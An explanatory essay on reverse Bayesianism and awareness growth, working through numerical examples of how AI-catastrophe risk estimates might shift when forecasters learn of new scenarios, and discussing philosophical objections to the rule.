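# Reverse Bayesianism and changes in AI risk estimates

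## What is reverse Bayesianism?

Reverse Bayesianism is a rule for changing one's degrees of belief after recognising a possibility one had overlooked. The possibilities already considered keep their probabilities relative to one another, so each loses the same fraction of its probability to the new one. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed and named the rule in *Reverse Bayesianism*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2013.

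The rule is relevant to AI risk because since about 2019 AI safety researchers have described several new ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and researchers and forecasters have estimated the probability of such a catastrophe. If people follow the rule, each added scenario should have reduced the probabilities of the older possibilities by the same proportion. But a new scenario might instead have raised the total risk by more than the rule allows, taken its probability mainly from one older scenario, or taken it from a category people had reserved for "something else".

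### Credences and ordinary learning

A credence is a person's degree of belief in something, given as a probability. Suppose someone is about to draw a ball from an urn and thinks it will be black, white or red. Exactly one of these will be true, so her credences must add up to 100%. Say they are 56% for black, 24% for white and 20% for red.

Now a friend who has looked into the urn tells her that it holds no red balls. The standard account of what she should do is Bayesian updating, also called conditionalisation. On learning A, her new credence in any B becomes her old credence in A and B together, divided by her old credence in A:

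P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Here A is "not red", to which she gave 80%. Black goes from 56% to 56/80, or 70%, and white from 24% to 24/80, or 30%. Black is still seven-thirds as probable as white. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson split conditionalisation into two requirements. The person becomes certain of what she has learned, and her credences conditional on it stay the same. They describe this as a conservative way of changing one's mind, since it changes only what the news directly affects.

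Bayesian updating only removes possibilities. Karni and Vierø describe the Bayesian's universe as shrinking with each piece of information. The formula requires a prior credence in whatever the person learns, and someone who has never thought of red balls has no prior credence in red. Treating her prior credence as zero doesn't help, because zero divided by any positive number is still zero. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) distinguishes a lack of information, which is not knowing which possibility is true, from a lack of conception, which is not knowing that something is possible. Information about the old possibilities does not fix a lack of conception.

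Awareness growth means coming to recognise a possibility that one had not considered. Karni and Vierø give the example of Columbus, who could consider that he might drown, turn back or reach India, but not that he might find a continent unknown to European geographers. Syphilis was a similar surprise to Europeans who already knew of other venereal diseases. Steele and Stefánsson count a person as unaware of a possibility whenever she could not factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further, even if the reason is only absent-mindedness. By this broad definition, a person can be unaware of a possibility when she is asked for a probability, even if it was published years earlier.

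### The rule and where it comes from

Write P₀ for a person's credences before her awareness grows and P₁ for her credences afterwards. Let E and F be any two of the old possibilities that exclude each other and had some positive credence. Then reverse Bayesianism is the condition

P₁(E) / P₁(F) = P₀(E) / P₀(F)

In the urn example, someone might at first think only of black and white, and give them probabilities of 70% and 30%. She then realises that the ball might be red, and on reflection gives red 20%. To keep the ratio between black and white the same, she must reduce both by the same factor. Their total falls from 100% to 80%, so the factor is 0.8. Black becomes 56% and white 24%.

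These are the numbers from the earlier example in reverse, which explains the name. If she now learned that there were no red balls, she would return to 70% and 30% by conditionalising.

Karni and Vierø derive the formula from assumptions about choice, in a framework where a "state" is a full specification of what each available act would lead to. With two acts and two possible consequences there are four states, and a newly discovered third consequence brings the number to nine. The key assumption, which they call awareness consistency, is that if two options have the same consequences in all the new states, a person who preferred one of them before the discovery must still prefer it afterwards.

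Two bets on the urn illustrate the link to probabilities. When black has a probability of 70% and white 30%, a bet that pays $3 on black is worth $2.10 on average, and so is a bet that pays $7 on white. Someone who cares only about average winnings is indifferent between them. Suppose she then becomes aware that red is possible, and neither bet pays anything on red. Awareness consistency requires her to remain indifferent, so black must still be seven-thirds as probable as white. At 56% and 24%, both bets are worth $1.68. If red's 20 percentage points had all come from black, the bet on black would have dropped to $1.50 while the bet on white stayed at $2.10. She would then have preferred the bet on white, even though the only change was the addition of a color on which neither bet pays.

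The original derivation assumed that people maximise expected utility, roughly the probability-weighted average of how much they value the outcomes. In *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) derived the same updating rules without this assumption, using weaker axioms.

The formula applies only when E and F are mutually exclusive. Steele and Stefánsson explain why with the example of a tenant who is wondering whether her rent will go up and whether her new neighbours will be noisy. Suppose she gives "rent goes up" 60%, "rent stays the same or falls" 40% and "noisy neighbours" 50%. She then realises that the landlord might sell the flat, and gives that 20%. The two rent possibilities fall to 48% and 32%, so their ratio stays the same. Noisy neighbours stay at 50%, because the neighbours could be noisy even if the flat is sold. The ratio of "rent goes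 up" to "noisy neighbours" has therefore changed from 60:50 to 48:50, although she has not been irrational. The same restriction matters for lists of AI scenarios, because a single catastrophe can fit two descriptions.

### Expansion and refinement

The landlord's sale is an example of expansion, where the new possibility lies outside all the old ones. Awareness can also grow by refinement, where an old possibility splits into finer ones. Steele and Stefánsson continue their story with the tenant hearing that the central bank may raise interest rates. This is refinement because it divides every possibility she was already aware of into a version with higher rates and a version without.

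Under the same rule, the old possibilities all lose some probability after an expansion but none after a refinement, because a refinement only divides a coarse possibility's probability among finer ones. Suppose the person at the urn realises that white balls come in glossy and matt. Black stays at 70%, and she splits the 30% between glossy white and matt white however she finds plausible.

A medical example in Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2021) shows how easily refinement can be confused with ordinary learning. A patient gives disease A a probability of 1/2 and diseases B and C 1/4 each. His doctor calls to tell him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. If he regards the variants as equally likely, splitting C gives each variant 1/8 and leaves A and B unchanged. Ruling out C2 then raises A to 4/7, B to 2/7 and C1 to 1/7. Someone who compared his credences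 before and after the call would see that the probabilities of all three diseases had changed, and might attribute this to his becoming aware of the variants, when the test result caused the whole change. Piermont notes that this can happen even with people who follow reverse Bayesianism exactly, because they may have taken in other information by the time anyone elicits their credences.

A discovery can also rule out an old possibility. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, imagine an injured athlete who thinks a painkiller gives him an even chance of competing next month. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive. This adds a consequence he had not considered, never competing again, and reduces his chance of competing next month on the drug to zero. The paper's generalised rule therefore preserves probability ratios only among the old possibilities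 that survive. It allows an old possibility to drop to zero, but not to lose half its probability while the other surviving possibilities keep all of theirs.

### A place for "something else"

Sensible people often suspect that their list is incomplete. They can allow for this with a catch-all, a category such as "none of the above" whose probability covers everything they have not named. Once the list has a catch-all, the difference between expansion and refinement becomes less clear. Piermont points out that one can represent any expansion as a refinement by including from the outset an event that collects "that which is not yet understood". Each discovery then separates out part of that event.

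A catch-all complicates testing the rule because it changes the prediction. Two people can follow the rule, think of the same new possibility and give it the same probability, yet change their other credences differently. The person at the urn might start with black at 56%, white at 24% and "some other colour" at 20%, then think of red and give it 10%. If she treats red as part of the catch-all, "some other colour" falls to 10% and black and white stay the same. Someone with no catch-all would have to take the 10% from black and white.

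Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a general theory of awareness should include a catch-all for "every other way the world might be". To define one, a person would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, and she lacks that. Some people are also unaware that they are unaware of anything, so a theory that gave everyone a catch-all would misdescribe them. Steele and Stefánsson do accept a more modest version, a placeholder for whatever the person thinks she may have left out. The "other" box on a questionnaire is probably best understood as such a placeholder.

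In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014, published in a journal in 2017), Karni and Vierø concede that their first model describes people who are repeatedly surprised but believe each time that their list is now complete. They add a residual consequence meaning "none of the above". After a discovery, the probability ratios among the fully described possibilities stay fixed, as in the first model. Ratios within the residual part also stay fixed, in the sense that each partly described state keeps its weight relative to the others when one adds up the finer states into which it has split. But the balance between the described part and the residual can change.

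The freedom is deliberate. Finding an unknown region of the Earth leaves fewer regions to find, so the residual should shrink. The discovery of the structure of DNA answered some questions and opened up many more, and a biologist might reasonably have come away thinking that more remained unknown than she had supposed. For the urn, with red discovered at 10%, the model permits all of the following:

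| Sense of what is still unknown | Black | White | Red | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 56% | 24% | – | 20% |
| Residual grows | 42% | 18% | 10% | 30% |
| Residual stays the same | 49% | 21% | 10% | 20% |
| Residual shrinks by as much as red gains | 56% | 24% | 10% | 10% |
| Residual shrinks by more than that | 59.5% | 25.5% | 10% | 5% |

If the residual stays the same or grows, the old named possibilities must all shrink in proportion. If it shrinks, Karni and Vierø call the effect on them "unpredictable", because the probabilities of black and white can even rise when a new possibility is discovered, as in the last row. The ratio of black to white is 7 to 3 in every row, so a test of the rule has to compare the old named possibilities with each other. We can learn little from a change in the probability of any one of them without a record of what happened to "other".

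### What the rule leaves open

In all these examples, the person supplied the probability of red herself. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine whether it should be 2% or 60%. The higher it is, the more the probabilities of the old possibilities fall, but they all fall by the same proportion.

Karni and Vierø acknowledge that this may look like a serious limitation, but reply that ordinary Bayesianism has a similar one. Bayesianism specifies exactly how to update a prior but does not supply the prior, just as their theory does not supply the probability of the new event. The parallel seems fair as a defence of the theory's structure. It is less help to someone who wants to predict how far a new scenario will move an estimate, because the rule gives no number for that.

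Chakravarty and colleagues borrow a term from statistics and call the new probabilities "partially identified". They narrow them down further by assuming act independence, which means that the result of one act carries no information about the result of another. Suppose a doctor has two drugs. She is certain that the first is safe and gives the second a 70% chance of being safe. She then discovers that the first drug can also cause harm, and puts the probability of that at 20%. Under reverse Bayesianism, the probability that both drugs are safe falls from 70% to 56%, and the probability that only the second harms falls from 30% to 24%. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how the remaining 20% divides between "only the first harms" and "both harm". Act independence divides it in the old proportions of 70 to 30, giving 14% and 6%.

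The 20% is still an input, which Chakravarty and colleagues assume the person learns along with the discovery. They also say that independence will often fail. Whether someone catches HIV from a shared needle and whether they catch it from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is in the population, so one result is informative about the other. An earlier draft, *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum 2020), applied the method to a regulator who must revise safety standards after discovering a new hazard. The method helps her spread a given probability over detailed outcomes, but she has to get the probability of the hazard from somewhere else.

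### A norm or a description

The literature treats reverse Bayesianism both as a standard that rational people ought to meet and as a claim about what people in fact do. Steele and Stefánsson formulate it as a condition that holds "according to any rational agent", and they trace its appeal to the same conservatism that makes conditionalisation attractive. For example, the thought that the landlord might sell seems to give no reason to change how probable noisy neighbours are relative to quiet ones. They then use counterexamples to argue that the rule cannot be a general requirement of rationality.

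Reverse Bayesianism is odd even as a norm. Some philosophers hold that conditionalisation governs a person's plans for responding to evidence, not the change in her beliefs when the evidence arrives. Steele and Stefánsson observe that this reading does not carry over easily to reverse Bayesianism, because nobody can plan for a particular possibility that she has not thought of. They offer a more modest alternative, in which the formula only defines what it means for credences to stay stable as awareness grows. On this view, a person whose credence ratios shift is unstable without being irrational.

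Karni and Vierø lean towards the descriptive reading, writing that their theory makes it possible to predict, "at least partially", how someone will behave when the unforeseen happens. Reverse Bayesianism could be a good norm that people violate, as they do with much of probability theory. It could also describe people accurately without being a good norm, if they keep their ratios fixed out of inertia when good reasoning would have changed them.

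Whether AI risk estimates moved in proportion when new scenarios appeared is a descriptive question, separate from whether they should have. Reverse Bayesianism is hard to test as a description from behaviour alone. Chakravarty and colleagues cite a criticism by the economists Chambers and Hayashi, who showed in 2018 that when the discovery is a new consequence, the model makes no distinctive prediction about which of the acts actually available to a person she will choose. Stated credences are more promising because researchers can read the ratios directly, provided that the same people gave numbers for the same mutually exclusive possibilities before and after the discovery.

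## What would each kind of change look like in the numbers?

Suppose someone puts the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%. She splits this into 4 percentage points for scenario A, 2 for scenario B and 4 for "other", meaning an AI catastrophe by some route she has not named. The remaining 90% is for no AI catastrophe. Scenario A could be AI systems seizing control and scenario B a terrorist group using AI to make a pathogen, but the arithmetic works for any two scenarios that can't both happen.

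She then hears of scenario N, which she had never considered, and on reflection gives it 3%. Her credences must still add up to 100%, so the 3 percentage points have to come from somewhere. Here are five possible sources:

| Where N's 3 points come from | No catastrophe | A | B | N | Other | Total AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before N | 90% | 4% | 2% | – | 4% | 10% |
| (a) Everything, in proportion | 87.3% | 3.88% | 1.94% | 3% | 3.88% | 12.7% |
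| (b) "No catastrophe" only | 87% | 4% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 13% |
| (c) "Other" only | 90% | 4% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 10% |
| (d) Scenario A only | 90% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 10% |
| (e) The older risks, in proportion | 90% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 3% | 2.8% | 10% |

In pattern (a) she multiplies every old number by 0.97. This is the simplest form of reverse Bayesianism, in which N lies outside everything she had considered and she treats "other" the same way as the rest of the old possibilities. In (b) she leaves the older scenarios alone and becomes less confident that nothing will go wrong. In (c) she decides that N is the sort of thing "other" was meant to cover. In (d), which is displacement, N takes most of A's probability. In (e) she keeps her total at 10%, which leaves 7 points for the older scenarios, so each of them shrinks by 30%.

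People could also mix these, for instance by taking one point from "other" and two from "no catastrophe".

### Which ratios survive

Here are the ratios before and after she hears of N:

| Pattern | A : B | A : no catastrophe | A : other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before N | 2 : 1 | 1 : 22.5 | 1 : 1 |
| (a) Everything, in proportion | 2 : 1 | 1 : 22.5 | 1 : 1 |
| (b) "No catastrophe" only | 2 : 1 | 1 : 21.75 | 1 : 1 |
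| (c) "Other" only | 2 : 1 | 1 : 22.5 | 4 : 1 |
| (d) Scenario A only | 1 : 2 | 1 : 90 | 1 : 4 |
| (e) The older risks, in proportion | 2 : 1 | 1 : 32.1 | 1 : 1 |

The ratio of A to B stays the same in every pattern except displacement from A. A researcher who found it unchanged could say that N's probability did not come mainly from one of the two, but not much more. The ratio of A to "no catastrophe" is a stricter test, because only (a) and (c) leave it unchanged. But in (b) it changes by only about 3%, and few people state probabilities precisely enough to show that. If the forecaster follows pattern (a) and rounds her answers to whole percentages, she will write down 87, 4, 2, 3 and 4, the same numbers as in the row for (b).

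A ratio can also appear to break because a label has come to cover less. If N is a special case of A that she would previously have counted under A, then she has refined A. In the old, broad sense, A still has 4% (1% plus 3%) and is still twice as probable as B. The numbers in (d) therefore show displacement if "A" meant the same thing both times, but they fit the rule if its meaning narrowed.

The same goes for (b). N might be a slow loss of human influence over politics and the economy that she had been counting under "no catastrophe". If she now counts it separately as a catastrophe, the 87% left in "no catastrophe" and the 3% for N still add up to 90%. Her total AI risk rises by 3 points even though she doesn't think any future is more likely than she did before.

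### What happens to total risk

Write r for her total AI risk before she hears of N, r' for the total afterwards, and n for the probability she gives N. The rule multiplies every old possibility by 1 − n, and "no catastrophe" is one of them. Its probability was 1 − r, so it becomes

1 − r' = (1 − n)(1 − r)

Multiplying out and rearranging gives

r' = r + n(1 − r)

In the example, this is 10% plus 3% of 90%, or 12.7%. N adds 3 points, but the combined probability of the older scenarios falls by 0.3 points, so the total rises by 2.7 points.

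The rule therefore predicts a rise in total AI risk in this case. If n is above zero and r is below 100%, r' must be larger than r. If someone accepts that N lies outside everything she had considered and gives it 3%, she breaks the rule by keeping her total at 10%.

The predicted rise depends on her starting estimate. The same 3% scenario adds 2.97 percentage points for someone who began at 1%, 1.5 points for someone at 50% and only 0.3 points for someone at 90%, because a person who already expects a catastrophe takes most of N's probability from other catastrophes. The rises also accumulate. If she learns of three new scenarios one after another, and gives each 3% when she learns of it, "no catastrophe" falls to 90% × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 82.1%, and total risk reaches 17.9%.

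Even a drastic change can comply with the rule. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests come back positive. If she initially thought a careful and a careless kitchen equally likely, a careless one is now 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one. She then realizes that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. If she considers this as plausible at the outset as each of the other two hypotheses, it is now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. The probability of a careless kitchen drops from near certainty to about 0.03%, but is still 3.2 million times that of a careful one.

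Total risk by itself is therefore a poor test of the rule, because some value of n will fit any rise. If we know only that someone went from 10% to 20%, we can solve the formula for n and conclude that she must have given the new scenario 11.1%. We can test the formula only if we also know what probability she gave N. If she gave it 3%, her total should be 12.7%. A total of 13% would mean that the older scenarios had lost nothing. A total of 16% would mean that they had gained probability, so hearing about N had made her think some other catastrophe more likely too.

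All this assumes that the scenarios exclude each other. In Chakravarty and colleagues' example, they can occur together. A safety regulator oversees two risky activities and discovers a third, whose outcome is independent of theirs. If there was a 90% chance that neither of the first two would cause harm, and the third has a 3% chance of causing harm, the chance of no harm at all falls to 87.3%, the same figure as in pattern (a). But the chance that the first activity causes harm doesn't change, because harm from the third can happen alongside it.

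Someone who thinks of AI scenarios as independent hazards in this way could report a total of 12.7% and leave A at 4%, B at 2% and "other" at 4%. The total matches (a), the scenario numbers match (b), and she has followed the rule. One clue to her reasoning is that her scenario probabilities now add up to 13%, slightly more than her total.

### What "other" might mean

Pattern (c) preserves every ratio between the named possibilities. "No catastrophe", A and B are in the ratio 90 to 4 to 2 before and after, and only "other" loses probability. Whether this complies with reverse Bayesianism depends on what "other" meant to her before she heard of N, and it could have meant several things.

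She may have had specific other scenarios in mind that she did not list, and N was not one of them. "Other" is then an old possibility like A or B, and the rule predicts pattern (a). Pattern (c) would break the rule, because A and "other" were equally probable before and A is now four times as probable as "other".

Alternatively, "other" covered every route she had not named, including routes she had not thought of. N was then part of "other" all along, and she has refined "other" by splitting it in two. The rule requires pattern (c), in which N's 3% and the remaining 1% add up to the old 4% and every other number stays the same. Pattern (a) would violate the rule, because it would raise the combined probability of N and "other" from 4% to 6.88% and lower A.

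This second understanding has a long history in the philosophy of science as a way to make room for new theories. Wenmackers and Romeijn quote the philosopher John Earman, who in 1992 described the catch-all as a well of probability for new theories, with scientists "drawing upon this well without disturbing the probabilities of previously formulated theories". Earman was not satisfied with the idea, partly because he worried that later theories would get smaller and smaller probabilities.

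In the example, moving 3 points from "other" to N leaves only 1% in "other", so the next scenario can get at most 1%, however plausible it seems. If she had thought N deserved 6%, she would have had to admit that her original 4% for "other" was too low.

Wenmackers and Romeijn describe two ways to avoid the problem, both of which leave the catch-all without a number. In the version they call "vocal", the catch-all's probability is an unknown, τ. A new hypothesis splits τ into the probability of that hypothesis and a smaller unknown, and no earlier probability changes. This is pattern (c) with a symbol in place of the number for "other", and because the symbol's value is unspecified, it can't visibly run out. In the "silent" version, the catch-all has no probability, not even a symbolic one. Every probability is conditional on the truth lying among the named hypotheses, and adding a new one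 shrinks all the old probabilities by the same factor.

The silent version is a good model of a questionnaire with no "other" box. Suppose our respondent follows pattern (c) but has to spread 100% over the named possibilities alone. Before N, she would divide her numbers by 0.96 and report 93.75% for "no catastrophe", 4.17% for A and 2.08% for B. Afterwards, she would divide by 0.99 and report 90.9%, 4.04%, 2.02% and 3.03% for N. Each old number has fallen by the same proportion, about 3%, and the risk she reports has risen from 6.25% to 9.1%. Her answers therefore look like pattern (a), although an "other" box would have shown probability moving from "other" to N while total risk stayed at 10%.

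"Other" may also be a free residual, as in the model by Karni and Vierø, where it can shrink, stay the same or grow after a discovery while the named possibilities keep their ratios. They define the change by willingness to bet. Someone's sense of ignorance is constant if she is as inclined to bet on a further surprise after the discovery as she was before it. Their "none of the above" would include unforeseen good outcomes too, so applying the model to a box for unnamed AI catastrophes takes a small adaptation. If u is the old probability of "other" and u' the new one, each old named possibility gets multiplied by

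(1 − n − u') / (1 − u)

With u at 4% and n at 3%, the different readings give these results:

| What "other" is | No catastrophe | A | B | N | Other | Total AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A category that excludes N | 87.3% | 3.88% | 1.94% | 3% | 3.88% | 12.7% |
| A category that contains N | 90% | 4% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 10% |
| A free residual that disappears | 90.9% | 4.04% | 2.02% | 3% | 0% | 9.1% |
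| A free residual that stays the same | 87.2% | 3.88% | 1.94% | 3% | 4% | 12.8% |
| A free residual that grows to 6% | 85.3% | 3.79% | 1.90% | 3% | 6% | 14.7% |

If the residual is free to change, then after someone discovers a catastrophe, N, and gives it a probability of 3%, the rule allows her total AI risk to fall, stay the same or rise by almost 5 points. She might lower the residual because she thinks N was probably the last important thing missing from her list, or raise it because she thinks that if she overlooked N, she must have overlooked a good deal more. Patterns (a) and (c) comply with the rule, but the other three break it because they change the ratio of A to "no catastrophe".

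Pattern (c) can also appear when a respondent's awareness has not grown. Karni and Vierø point out that "none of the above" can stand for outcomes a person knows about but neglected when she drew up her list. Similarly, a respondent who already has N in mind may include it in the 4% she gives to "other" because the questionnaire doesn't list it. When a later questionnaire does, she moves 3 percentage points from "other" to N.

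### Why conditional shares say so little

One way to ask about scenarios separately from total risk is to ask for conditional shares, such as the probability that A was the cause, given that an AI catastrophe happens. Each share is the scenario's probability in the first table divided by the total risk in the same row.

| Pattern | A | B | N | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before N | 40% | 20% | – | 40% |
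| (a) Everything, in proportion | 30.6% | 15.3% | 23.6% | 30.6% |
| (b) "No catastrophe" only | 30.8% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| (c) "Other" only | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| (d) Scenario A only | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| (e) The older risks, in proportion | 28% | 14% | 30% | 28% |

A's share falls by about a quarter in pattern (a), although nothing has displaced it. We should expect an older scenario's share to fall whenever N draws on anything besides "other". Only a fall in A's share relative to B's suggests displacement.

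The shares hardly distinguish (a) from (b). A's share is 30.6% under (a) and 30.8% under (b), because the two patterns differ mainly in how much "no catastrophe" loses, and a conditional share leaves "no catastrophe" out. Larger numbers help only slightly more. If someone starts with a total of 40%, including 16% for A, and gives N 20%, her total rises to 52% under (a) and 60% under (b), which is a clear difference. A's share falls to 24.6% under (a) and 26.7% under (b).

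Pattern (e), with A at 28%, looks a little easier to pick out, but only because the example fixes N at 3% overall. In (a), (b) and (e), the older scenarios stay in the ratio 2 to 1 to 2, so N's share determines all the others. If she had held her total at 10% and given N 2.36% instead of 3%, her shares would have been identical to those in (a). From conditional shares, we can see that N's probability came from A or from "other", but not whether total AI risk went up.

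### Why medians can mislead

A published estimate is often a group's median, the middle answer when we line up everyone's answers from lowest to highest. The ratio between two medians can change even if the ratio between each member's own two estimates stays the same.

Suppose Xenia, Yusuf and Zoe each have a list containing only "no catastrophe", A and B. When they hear of N, Xenia and Zoe give it a probability of 10% and Yusuf gives it 50%. All three follow reverse Bayesianism exactly, so Xenia and Zoe multiply their old probabilities by 0.9, and Yusuf halves his.

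| | A before | B before | A after | B after | A : B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenia | 8% | 2% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 4 : 1 |
| Yusuf | 6% | 6% | 3% | 3% | 1 : 1 |
| Zoe | 2% | 4% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 1 : 2 |
| Median | 6% | 4% | 3% | 3% | – |

The median for A has halved, while the median for B has fallen by a quarter, so their ratio has gone from 3:2 to 1:1. The median for "no catastrophe" has fallen by a tenth, from 90% to 81%. Nobody in the group thinks that N has displaced A, but someone who saw only the medians would naturally conclude that it had.

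This happens because the medians for A and B need not come from the same person. Before N, Yusuf gave the middle answer for A and Zoe gave the middle answer for B. Afterwards, Yusuf gave both. The ratio would also have changed if he had given N 20% instead of 50%, since the medians would then be 4.8% and 3.6%, a ratio of 4 to 3 instead of 3 to 2. If all three people had given N the same probability, every number would have shrunk by the same factor and the ratio of the medians would have stayed the same. But people don't usually agree on how probable a new scenario is.

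Medians can also fail to show a change in one person's ratio. If Xenia alone had cut A from 8% to 6.5% and left B at 2%, her ratio of A to B would have changed, but the medians would have stayed the same.

Arithmetic means have the same problem. In the example, the mean for A goes from 4/3 of the mean for B to 10/7 of it. Geometric means keep the ratio, because each person's A and B shrink by the same factor, which cancels out, but they are useless if anyone answers 0%. If the individual answers are available, it is easier to calculate each person's ratio of A to B and take the median of those ratios, which in the example is 1 to 1 both before and after.

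## When should a new possibility change the ratio between old ones?

If reverse Bayesianism is a general requirement of rationality, discovering a new possibility should never change the ratio between old ones. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that some discoveries do favour one old possibility over another, and that a person who changes her ratios in response is not irrational. Their argument needs three premises: that noticing a new possibility can be evidence about how old ones compare, that rational people respond to evidence, and that the cases where this happens involve real awareness growth. Nobody in the debate denies the second premise. The disagreement is about whether the discovery itself is the evidence, and whether the examples involve real awareness growth.

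### When the discovery is evidence

In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. The suggestion makes an affair seem less probable to him relative to a warm friendship.

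Suppose, using invented numbers, that before that evening he thought a warm friendship ten times as probable as an affair. He would have put the chance of such a visit at 50% if they were having an affair and 1% if they were only friends, so the visit multiplies the odds of an affair by 50, from 1:10 to 5:1. Once he thinks of the party, he realises that friends had more reason to meet in secret than he had allowed for, and he raises the 1% to 10%. The visit should then have multiplied the odds by only 5, to 1:2. The visit is now much weaker evidence of an affair, although he has seen nothing new since.

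In Wenmackers and Romeijn's restaurant example, the contaminated test strips were a third hypothesis alongside the careful and the careless kitchen, so the ratio between the two kitchens could stay the same. The surprise party is different because it explains why warm friends might behave this way, rather than competing with the hypothesis that the friendship is warm.

In another example from Steele and Stefánsson, nineteenth-century physicists could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed, but they had not thought of special relativity. When Einstein proposed it, physicists' relative confidence in the two answers changed. This example is less clean than the party, because physicists also came to accept the theory, and some of the change must have come from ordinary evidence in its favour.

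In the third example, which involves refinement, someone is deciding whether to go to a cinema that will be showing a French or German film, either a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that the language might be easy or difficult. She considers the owner simple-minded, so she expects easy language, and she associates easy language with thrillers. If she gives easy language an 80% chance, and a thriller a 70% chance if the language is easy and 30% if it is difficult, then her probability for a thriller should be 62%. If she started at 50% for each genre, the rule would keep her at 50%, because she has only divided up possibilities she already had.

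### Are these real counterexamples?

One objection is that the cinemagoer was correcting a mistake, since she already knew what the owner was like and should have expected a thriller from the start. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she could not have drawn that conclusion, because she had never considered that a film's language could make it easy or difficult. In their later book, they add that if a discovery shows someone that her earlier beliefs were flawed, it is hard to see why she should have to preserve the ratios in them.

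A defender of the rule could also reply that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once the man has thought of the party. The old proposition would then have kept its ratios, and he would have stopped using it. Steele and Stefánsson call this reply ad hoc. The reply would also leave the rule with very little content, because if every discovery replaces all of a person's propositions, she has no old ratios to preserve.

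A more promising defence divides the change into two steps. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, imagines someone who thinks that only two horses, Speedy and Steady, can enter a race, and who has carefully estimated the chances of each. At the last minute she hears that a third horse is running, about which she knows nothing. Under Bradley's principle of Conservatism, you shouldn't revise any part of your credences unless what you learn gives you a reason to. Hearing of the third horse gives her no reason to favour Speedy over Steady, so the ratio between their chances should stay the same. Bradley makes an exception for horses whose performance depends on how many are running, since she would then have gained information as well as awareness of the third horse.

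Bradley accepts that thinking of a new possibility can lead to inferences that change the old ratios, as in Steele and Stefánsson's examples, but wants to model those inferences as a separate step, "downstream" of the discovery. Steele and Stefánsson had already rejected this kind of defence. The man receives no message between thinking of the party and doubting the affair, so the supposed second step would be an odd kind of learning with no apparent cause.

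Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, suggest that a person can learn from a discovery alone that she had been missing something. In their example, a man watches someone take questionable actions. He believes he very likely understands the whole situation, so he concludes that the other person is irrational. He then becomes aware of a fact he had overlooked. Since he evidently did not understand the whole situation, the other person may have had good reasons. In Piermont's version, the two are playing a card game, and the man discovers that the game has two variants. He changes his mind about his opponent before he has learned the rules of either variant.

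Halpern and Piermont model this with "shadow propositions", placeholders for whatever a person suspects he is unaware of. Suppose the man is 80% confident that he has the full picture, in which case the other person must be irrational. He gives the remaining 20% to missing something, in which case there is a 75% chance that the other person is rational. Overall, he thinks the other person is 85% likely to be irrational and 15% likely to be rational. When he discovers that he was missing something, he rules out the first case, and the probability that the other person is rational rises to 75%. Ordinary conditionalisation has changed the ratio of irrational to rational from 17:3 to 1:3.

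This explains some changes in ratios, but not the one in the surprise party example. The man there changed his mind because of what he had overlooked, and learning that he had overlooked something unrelated would not have had the same effect. Bradley's dispute with Steele and Stefánsson is partly about how to describe this change. Both sides agree that the ratio of his credence in an affair to his credence in a friendship should end up lower. They disagree about whether he passed through a stage at which the old ratio still held, and nobody can check that from his reported credences alone.

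### When the new possibility resembles an old one

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) uses two examples to raise a different problem. In one, a guest in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord hears someone singing in the shower and thinks it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. It then occurs to her that there might be another tenant. In the other, someone is about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She then becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

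Suppose each person gives the new possibility 20%. These are the credences that seem reasonable:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 50% | 40% |
| Bob | 50% | 40% |
| Another tenant | – | 20% |
| | | |
| Heads | 50% | 50% |
| Tails, with a lion | 50% | 30% |
| Tails, with Stonehenge | – | 20% |

The guest continues to treat the landlord and Bob as equally likely, as the rule requires. The person watching the coin should not do the same for heads and lion, because that would give heads 40% and tails 60% on a fair coin. Yet both people started with an even split and discovered a third possibility incompatible with the other two. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule will give the right answer in both cases.

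The difference lies in where the original 50% came from. The person watching the coin had no particular evidence about lions and gave the lion 50% because she gave tails 50%. Stonehenge is another way for the coin to land tails. When a new possibility shares the feature that gave an old one its probability, it is reasonable to take most or all of the new one's probability from the old one.

The examples also show that the rule can contradict itself. Before her discovery, the guest gave 50% to "a tenant is singing", because Bob was the only tenant she knew of. If she must keep the landlord exactly as likely as "a tenant" and exactly as likely as Bob, the other tenant can only get 0%.

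Mahtani proposes that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered, and that these attitudes determine what happens when the possibilities come to mind. The guest, who has not thought of another tenant, would be only mildly surprised to find one if this were her first visit to what looked like communal accommodation. She would be astonished if Bob and the landlord were close friends whose small flat she knew well.

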